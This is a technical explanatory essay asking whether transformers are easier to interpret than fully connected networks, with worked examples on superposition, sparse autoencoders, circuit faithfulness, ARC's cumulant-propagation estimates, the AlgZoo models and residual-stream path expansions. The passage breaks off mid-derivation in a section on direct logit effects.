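# Are Transformers Easier to Interpret than Fully Connected Networks?

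## Fully connected networks, transformers and what it means to interpret them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training adjusts the numbers in those multiplications, called weights, until the outputs fit a body of data. People design the training procedure but don't choose the individual weights, so a network can do a task well without its developers knowing how. The field of interpretability tries to explain how. In its mechanistic branch, researchers examine the weights and the intermediate values, called activations, change some of them, and try to work out the procedure the network carries out.

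How hard a network is to interpret may depend on its design. The simplest design is the fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines fully connected layers with several other kinds of parts. It now underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, names it as the field's primary subject of study. Whether the added parts make a network easier or harder to explain is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

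### The fully connected network

A fully connected network with two layers of weights computes

$$y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of numbers. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are lists of constants (biases), and $\phi$ is a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for $\phi$ is $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of $\phi(W_1 x + b_1)$ form the hidden layer, and each entry is a neuron. Without $\phi$ and the biases, the network would only multiply $x$ by the single matrix $W_2 W_1$, so the second layer would add nothing.

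Deeper networks repeat the same step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on AI alignment theory, gives the general form without biases:

$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(2)}\phi(W^{(1)}x)) \cdots \big).$$

One small case is easy to run by hand. Take a single input number $x$ and two neurons. Give the first neuron an input weight of 1 and the second an input weight of −1, set both output weights to 1, and leave out the biases. The network then computes

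$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

For $x = 3$ the neurons hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For $x = -2$ they hold 0 and 2, and the output is 2. The complete explanation is that the network computes the absolute value of $x$, with one neuron handling positive inputs and the other handling negative ones.

Training can find this solution. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with three inputs and six neurons to output the absolute value of each input, and it learned to use one positive and one negative neuron per input. They then trained a network with 100 inputs and only 40 neurons. When the inputs were usually zero, this network computed approximate absolute values for more inputs than it had neurons, and many of its neurons contributed to several of these computations. So even a simple network trained on a simple task can be hard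 to interpret.

### The transformer block

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector and then updates all the vectors in a series of blocks. If $h$ stands for the vectors that enter a block, one at each position in the sequence, the block performs two additions:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h)$$

$$h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

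The term $\text{MLP}$ is the two-layer formula from above. The block applies it to each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. $\text{Attn}$ is the attention layer. Following the additions back through all the blocks gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

so the vectors at any depth equal the original token vectors plus everything that the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix converts the sum into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

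Attention moves information between positions, in proportions that depend on the input. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has a part that sets which positions to draw on (the QK circuit) and a part that sets what to copy from them (the OV circuit). Residual connections, the "$h\,+$" in each line, make every layer add to the earlier results instead of replacing them. Normalisation, which the formulas above leave out, rescales the vectors before they enter each layer, so the effect of one contribution depends on the size of the whole sum.

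### Neurons, features and superposition

The neuron is the obvious unit to try to interpret. In a hidden layer, the non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which gives individual entries a special status. No such function acts in the residual stream. One could rotate every vector there, adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and get a network with identical behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues generally reserve the word "neuron" for entries in a hidden layer.

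Even there, individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an older vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues define the term slightly more strictly, requiring that the neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that changing its value affect behaviour related to both.

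If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual alternative is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in the space of activations. A feature can involve many neurons, each only slightly, and one neuron can contribute to many features. The term is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and mainly used it to mean, roughly, a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron.

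Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. The idea is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Three features in a plane are enough to show how this can work. Point them 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

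The toy network of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of feature values $x$ to $h = Wx$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. It then tries to recover the list as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$. For the three directions above,

$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $b$ is zero and only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly even though it stores three features in two dimensions. If the first two features are both on at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU changes the −1 to 0. The output then identifies the right two features, but each at half its strength. If all three are on at strength 1, their directions cancel and every readout is zero.

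The triangle is worth using if features rarely coincide. Suppose each feature is on one time in twenty, independently of the others, always at strength 1. Exactly one feature is then on 19 times as often as exactly two, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. Storing two features exactly and ignoring the third gives an error of 0.05, more than ten times as much. Without the ReLU, the triangle's error rises to 0.079, which is worse than ignoring a feature. Elhage and colleagues give the general result that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. In one of their experiments, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear network kept the five most important features whatever the data looked like. The network with a ReLU did the same when features were usually on, but represented more of them as they became rarer.

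The entries of −0.5 in the matrix cause a second difficulty. They connect unrelated features, and a reader without context could easily mistake them for part of the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such entries interference weights and have come to see them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

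All of these toy networks are small fully connected ones without attention, so superposition is not unique to transformers. It is less certain how much superposition large models contain. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic neurons even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. A polysemantic neuron on its own is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

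### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sums of a few features out of a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. For an activation vector $a$ it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}},$$

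and training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than $a$, and each entry is the strength of one candidate feature, whose direction is the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The error term rewards accurate reconstruction, while the second term, which adds up the entries of $f$, pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ must usually have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of $f$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making $f$ any sparser.

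In the triangle example, an SAE with three entries could use $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder, with all biases at zero. Given the point $(-0.5, 0.87)$, it would return 0, 1, 0, meaning that the second feature is on. Given a point where two features are on together, it would return half the correct value for each, so an SAE of this form can have the right dictionary and still reconstruct some activations badly.

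Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method at a more realistic size, decomposing a layer of 512 neurons in a transformer language model into more than 4,000 features. Many SAE features are far easier to describe than neurons are. Barez and colleagues list several problems with the method. The sparsity penalty tends to make features activate too weakly. Features can duplicate one another, and a general feature can fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. Dictionary learning may also return interpretable features even where no superposition exists, so finding such features does not prove that the network uses them.

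### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Examining units alone is not enough to explain a computation, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means overwriting some activations with values that carry no information about the input, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and measuring what changes. Zero ablation replaces the activations with zeros, while mean ablation replaces each one with that unit's average activation over some set of inputs.

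The choice between zero and mean ablation matters even for the absolute-value network. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the positive neuron's average activation is 0.25. With zero ablation of that neuron, an input of 0.8 gives an output of 0, while an input of −0.8 still gives the correct 0.8. With mean ablation, the same two inputs give 0.25 and 1.05, so there are also errors on inputs where the neuron was inactive. Zero ablation is simpler, but in a large network it can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

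Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the original network computes. For circuits there is a standard score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it with a measure $m$ of the behaviour. In their main test, $m$ is the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect verb form after a phrase such as "The parents" ("are" against "is"). The score is

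$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the candidate units ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. A companion score, completeness, puts the model without the circuit in place of $C$. It should be close to 0, because otherwise other parts of the network can do the same job.

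A circuit's score depends on the inputs used to test it. On positive numbers, with zero ablation, the positive neuron alone is a perfect circuit for the absolute value, with faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. On negative numbers, its faithfulness is 0. A circuit that scores well on a narrow test set may therefore describe only part of a mechanism. Perfect scores are also rare outside toy cases. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance.

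### What "easier to interpret" can mean

People who call one network easier to interpret than another may have any of four things in mind.

People who call a network interpretable may mean that a person can understand its individual neurons. The absolute-value network meets this standard, since "$x$ when $x$ is positive" fully describes one of its neurons. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not. One practical way to test an explanation is to check whether people who have seen it predict the network's behaviour better than people who have not.

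People who call a network interpretable may mean that small circuits reproduce its behaviour. Arora and colleagues measure circuit size in neurons, and found that about 200 from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, were enough for near-perfect scores on the verb test. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, count connections instead, and they call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Their caution is fair, because a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can describe.

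In a more demanding sense, interpreting a network means being able to predict its behaviour from the weights without running it. This is easy for the absolute-value network. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, each neuron averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, and both output weights are 1, so the average output is about 0.80. ARC has a similar method for wide fully connected networks with random weights, and it is more accurate than running the network on sampled inputs with the same amount of computation. Trained networks are much harder. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models, ARC writes that it would consider matching sampling on a model with just 432 parameters a major breakthrough.

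Finally, they may mean that each explanation takes less labour or computing. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Cross-layer transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate MLP layers with a few active features at a time. Barez and colleagues report that training one set of them for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours.

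These standards can give different results for the same network. ARC's random networks have learned nothing, so their neurons stand for nothing in particular, but their average output can be predicted from the weights. By contrast, many units in a large language model with a good feature dictionary have readable descriptions, which took computing time to produce, but nobody can derive the model's average behaviour from those descriptions. Anyone who claims that transformers are easier or harder to interpret than fully connected networks therefore needs to say which standard they are using.

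A transformer's additional parts could make it harder to interpret than a fully connected network, because there is more to explain, or easier, because the work is divided among them. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) gives a nearly complete account of the attention and embedding steps in a transformer with one layer and one head, but warns that interactions between successive updates make deeper models with more heads harder to interpret. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue that because layers add to the residual stream, researchers can examine the contribution of a single head or MLP layer without treating the model as one inseparable non-linear system. They also single out the MLP layers as especially opaque. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers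 without MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding those layers than in understanding attention.

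## How much of a plain fully connected network can be explained

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For any given input to a plain ReLU network, which of the two each neuron does is fixed, so the whole network reduces to a single matrix that explains the output exactly. Explaining the network's behaviour over all inputs is much harder.

### One matrix for each on-off pattern

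Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and no biases:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input $(3, 1)$ the neurons receive 2, 4 and −1, so the first two are on and the third is off. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Then the network computes

$$y = W_2 D W_1 x = 3x_1 - x_2,$$

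which is 8. On the input $(1, 3)$ the neurons receive −2, 4 and 5. Now the second and third are on, the formula becomes $2x_1 - x_2$, and the output is −1. Neither formula is an approximation. Each holds exactly for every input that produces the same on-off pattern. A deeper network works the same way, with one diagonal matrix per hidden layer:

$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)} D_L W^{(L)} \cdots D_1 W^{(1)} x .$$

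The trouble is that $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns. In the small example, only six of the eight possible patterns occur, because the second neuron's input always equals three times the first neuron's plus twice the third's. The second neuron therefore can't be off while both of the others are on, or on while both are off. Wide layers often have no such restrictions. If 256 inputs feed 256 neurons through an invertible matrix, then for any values the neurons might receive, there is an input that produces them, so all $2^{256}$ patterns (about $10^{77}$) occur in the first layer alone. Calculating the network's average output this way would require knowing how often each pattern occurs and what its matrix does to the inputs that produce it.

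### An average output from the weights alone

One alternative is to describe how the activations are distributed across inputs, rather than what they are for each input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called cumulant propagation. The method starts from a known input distribution, approximates the distribution of the activations at each layer in turn, and estimates the mean output without running the network on any input.

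The first layer is easy to do by hand. If a neuron receives a standard normal value $z$, its output has the same mean as in the absolute-value network, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}[\text{ReLU}(z)] = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341 .$$

The $\tfrac12$ is the average of the squared output: $z^2$ averages 1, and ReLU keeps only the positive half.

Now suppose that a neuron in the second layer receives the difference between two such outputs, $h_1 - h_2$, whose inputs are independent. The means cancel and the variances add, so the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat it as normal, its standard deviation is 0.826 and its average after a ReLU is $0.826 \times 0.399 \approx 0.329$. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17 per cent too high. The approximation is poor here because $h_1 - h_2$ is exactly zero a quarter of the time,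 when both neurons are off. The method suits wide networks better, because a sum of many independent terms is close to normal. With 100 neurons in the first layer, half entering with a positive weight and half with a negative weight of the same size, the error drops to about 0.1 per cent.

Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so the calculation also needs their covariances. The version that tracks means and covariances repeats these steps at every layer:

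1. Multiply the vector of means by the weight matrix $W$, and replace the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by $W \Sigma W^\top$.
2. Compute each neuron's output mean and variance as above, using a normal distribution with that neuron's own mean and variance.
3. Multiply the covariance between two different neurons $i$ and $j$ by $c_i c_j$.

For ReLU, $c_i$ is the probability that neuron $i$ is on, and it replaces the exact account's 0 or 1 for that neuron.

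Means and covariances are the first two orders of a family of statistics called cumulants. All cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In the two-neuron example, including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, about a third of the way to the true value. Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. For random networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, the mean squared error of their estimate falls as $1/n^K$, but the number of cumulants to track also grows with $K$.

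To reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in a network of width $n$, sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. Each input takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, for a total of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The best version of cumulant propagation needs order $n/\varepsilon^2$, which at width 256 is 256 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and error targets of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, but most of the experiments use ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

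In a random network of large width $n$, the covariance between two different neurons is small, typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a formula that keeps only its leading term is accurate. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the same approximation is inaccurate for it. Wu and colleagues therefore treat variance terms separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

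They tested the method on random ReLU networks, using the average over $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) sampled inputs as ground truth. With width 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, and in some cases even lower. With two hidden layers, the error was around 1,000 times lower.

The result for rare events may matter more. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much compute as running 5,700 sampled inputs, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling that many inputs will usually find no cases at all, and when it does find one, it overestimates the probability a hundredfold. The baseline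 that came closest estimated means, variances and third-order cumulants from samples and fed them through the final threshold, so much of the advantage comes from computing those cumulants more accurately.

### The matching sampling principle

Why use sampling as the yardstick? ARC conjectures that a method which reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this matching sampling principle as follows. For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, no longer than the weights themselves up to a constant factor, such that

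$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big],$$

with a running time no greater than that of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The right-hand side is the error one would get from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The extra input $c$, which stands for "context", is there to close a loophole. Without it, $\pi$ could just contain the answer. With it, the same explanation has to serve for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

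The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC doesn't define this word formally, but it means roughly that the estimator must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$ unless $\pi$ contained a reason to expect an output of 1 on other inputs.

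An explanation in this sense doesn't have to be understandable to a person. ARC expects that it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and intends for an algorithm to use it. This applies the standard of predicting behaviour from the weights, whether or not individual neurons are readable.

The principle remains a conjecture. ARC also considered a stronger version, in which mechanistic estimators would always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports that this holds for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, so the stronger version is false in general. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic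 estimators match sampling.

### Trained weights and greater depth

In a random network, small groups of neurons are unlikely to be strongly dependent, but training destroys this convenient property. Strong dependence can make the covariance estimate wrong, as it does in the absolute-value network, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Its two neurons receive inputs with covariance −1, and each is on half the time, so step 3 above gives a covariance of $-1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = -0.25$ between their outputs. The correct value is −0.159. The estimate of the network's mean is still right, but the estimated variance is 0.18 instead of 0.36, and this error would carry into any later layer.

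An exact covariance formula would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with dependencies that involve three or more neurons at once. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, then every pair among $a$, $b$ and $ab$ has zero covariance, although any two of them determine the third. Training can create such dependencies wherever they lower the loss, and tracking every cumulant of every order would be infeasible.

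The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that the estimator will need some form of "advice" about which higher-order dependencies to track, updated after each training step. So far this is mostly a plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such a problem. The group has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Wu and colleagues also tried using their estimates for training. They successfully trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, but the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the smaller network stops being random as soon as it starts to learn.

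Even with random weights, the method becomes less accurate as depth increases. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, and their test results roughly agree. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. At width 256 and eight hidden layers, the version with $K = 4$ was already less accurate than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore opened the problem to the public in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Its first main phase used random networks of width 256 and depth 32. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the pseudonymous entrant skibidi toilet (2026), uses the fact that doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. The average over normally distributed inputs is therefore a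 known constant times an average over directions. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) estimated the average over directions by running every network on the same set of well-spread points. This gave a mean squared error of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the contest's sampling reference, at a depth where cumulant propagation works poorly. But the improvement comes from running the network on better-chosen inputs, so it adds little to our understanding of the weights.

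Wall-clock time is a less fundamental limit. Cumulant propagation often does worse than sampling when compute is measured in seconds instead of arithmetic operations, although it still does better with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this disadvantage to a small share of the operations, which they implemented inefficiently in Python.

### What a transformer would require

Each step of the derivation relies on the plain layered form, in which a matrix multiplication alternates with a function that acts on one number at a time. A residual connection changes this by adding a layer's input to its output, and the two are correlated. For a standard normal $x$, the sum $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ has variance

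$$1 + 0.341 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.341,$$

where 0.5 is the covariance between $x$ and $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Adding the two variances alone would give 1.341. So the method has to carry these cross terms along, at every order that it tracks. For means and covariances the work is done: Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derived exact formulas for residual layers with ReLU and several other activation functions, assuming that each layer's input is normal.

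Attention is a bigger departure from a plain fully connected network. A head scores each position by multiplying activations by other activations, and a product of normal variables isn't normal. The product of two independent standard normal variables has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth power averages 9, compared with 3 for a standard normal variable. A sum of many such products is closer to normal, which might help in wide heads. The head then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. Each attention weight therefore depends on all the scores, so the expansion that Wu and colleagues use for functions of one number no longer applies. The head also multiplies those weights by vectors it computes from the same activations. A good estimator for random transformers may still be possible, but someone would have to derive new rules for it.

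ARC worked on transformers before it turned to plain networks. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* covers earlier work on rare outputs of language models, in which methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling. Importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still. The team then moved to random MLPs as a simpler case. *Competing with sampling* lists random transformers as an open question, and *A Mike's-Eye View*, from June 2026, mentions extending the MLP work to transformers as something ARC could ask an outside academic to do. ARC's other results of 2026 do not cover attention. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats problems such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, and the December note on the stronger conjecture deals with formulas, tensors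 and linear operators.

### AlgZoo: very small trained networks

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026 to see how well tiny trained networks can be explained. It is a collection of recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The three models that ARC analyses in detail are all RNNs, so AlgZoo doesn't yet show whether its transformers are any easier to interpret.

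An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t).$$

The three RNNs have to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Written out over the whole sequence, each one is a deep fully connected ReLU network that uses the same weights at every layer and takes in one new number at each layer. Reusing the weights makes the network harder to analyze. ARC expects even random RNNs to be much harder to analyze than random MLPs, because applying the same weights repeatedly can produce interesting structure by chance.

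ARC counts a model as fully understood if an estimate of its accuracy passes a test called surprise accounting. Every check in the explanation that could have turned out otherwise adds bits to a total. Checking whether one weight is positive, for instance, adds one bit. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the true accuracy adds more. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. An explanation that lists everything the network does would fail because it would contain too many unexplained coincidences.

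The smallest of the three has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC explained it one on-off region at a time. In each region the difference between the two outputs is a linear function, $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$ with both coefficients positive, and the model is right if the correct coefficient is larger or if the two are nearly equal. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients took a total of 4 bits for four of the regions and about 22 for the other two, where the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,000. The sum, about 40 bits, is plausibly how many bits training put into the model, so ARC considers the model fully understood.

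Checking regions one by one soon takes too much computation, because their number grows exponentially with depth. For the next model, with 32 parameters and three inputs, ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Its estimate did about as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. This is the largest model in the collection that ARC believes it more or less understands.

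The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Some of its parts are quite readable. Neurons 2 and 4 have almost no input from the rest of the network, and to a good approximation they follow

$$h_2 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4).$$

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the current one, and neuron 4 holds how much the current number exceeds it. On the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and neuron 4 takes 0.5, 0.7 and 0. Neuron 7 uses both to compute how far the current number falls short of the largest so far. Neurons 1 and 6 do the same with one particular earlier number left out of the maximum. ARC extended the idea by hand into a model with 22 neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time.

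But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the neurons in its handmade version. It also couldn't account for the approximation errors, which are more significant for the more complex neurons. This left ARC with a partly readable circuit and no estimate of the accuracy. That is a failure by ARC's own standard, though an interpretability researcher with looser standards might have been fairly pleased with it.

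Several people have since tried to complete the explanation. In the discussion of ARC's post, one reader fitted the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fit very well ($R^2 = 0.992$), but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behavior. Keane found that removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so there was no small circuit to isolate. He then noticed that after a large input the on-off pattern follows a fairly stable sequence, which let him merge the remaining steps into one matrix for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. This is the exact local account again, and it works here because relatively few patterns matter. When asked to estimate the accuracy from his analysis, though, Keane described those matrices and wasn't sure that this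 met the request.

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote in a reply to readers of his *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks exhaustively, and that doing so for the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Another commenter there reports having computed the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly matching the sampled figure. The code is private, and the exact match is a reason for doubt, since even a million random inputs leave an uncertainty of about 0.0002 in an accuracy near 95 per cent. More likely, both numbers come from the same set of inputs, and the method sorts observed errors by cause without predicting how many there will be. ARC's proposed test would show whether the method can predict accuracy, by adding noise to the weights and checking whether it still gives the right accuracy for many altered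 copies of the model.

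## Residual connections and normalisation

In a plain fully connected network, whatever the first layer computes has to pass through every later layer to reach the output. Residual connections add shorter routes, which should make it easier to divide a network into parts and explain them one at a time. How much easier depends on two complications, the non-linear response of later layers and normalisation.

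### Splitting a network into paths

Take two layers that act on a single number, the first multiplying it by 0.5 and the second by 0.2. Without residual connections, the network multiplies its input by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With them, it multiplies by

$$(1 + 0.5)(1 + 0.2) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.8 .$$

Each term is the contribution of one path from input to output. The 1 comes from the input passing straight through, the 0.5 from the path through the first layer only, the 0.2 from the path through the second layer only, and the 0.1 from the path through both. The plain network has only the last path, which supplies one eighteenth of the residual network's total.

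A path can either go through a layer or skip it, so $L$ layers give $2^L$ paths. The same expansion works with matrices:

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1 .$$

Elhage and colleagues rewrote small attention-only transformers as sums of paths, treating each head's attention pattern as given. A model with one attention layer has one path per head plus a direct path from the current token to the output. The direct path can't carry information from other positions, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The number of paths grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 48 blocks with two residual additions each, which makes $2^{96}$ paths, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Such a large expansion is useful only if nearly all of its terms are negligible.

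The term $A_2A_1$ also shows how two layers communicate. If the first layer writes to the stream through an output matrix $W_O^1$ and the second reads from it through an input matrix $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ gives the strength of every connection between them. These products, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, exist for any pair of layers, however far apart. If one head writes only to the first coordinate of the stream and a later head reads only the second, their virtual weight is zero and the later head receives nothing directly from the earlier one. This can happen in practice because a head usually works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

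Multiplying out the brackets is only valid if the layers are linear. If the first layer computes $g$ and the second computes $f$, the output is

$$x + g(x) + f\big(x + g(x)\big),$$

and the last term doesn't split into $f(x) + f(g(x))$ unless $f$ is linear. It is easy to confuse two claims here. The final stream is always a sum of $L + 1$ terms, namely the input and the output of each layer. It is a sum of $2^L$ separate paths only if the layers are linear, and MLP layers aren't.

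### Reading off direct effects

The sum of $L + 1$ terms is enough for a simple accounting method. At the end of a transformer, the model normalises the final stream $r$ and takes its dot product with a vector $w_t$ for each possible next token $t$. If normalisation only divided by a fixed number $\sigma$, the logit of token $t$ would be

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma},$$

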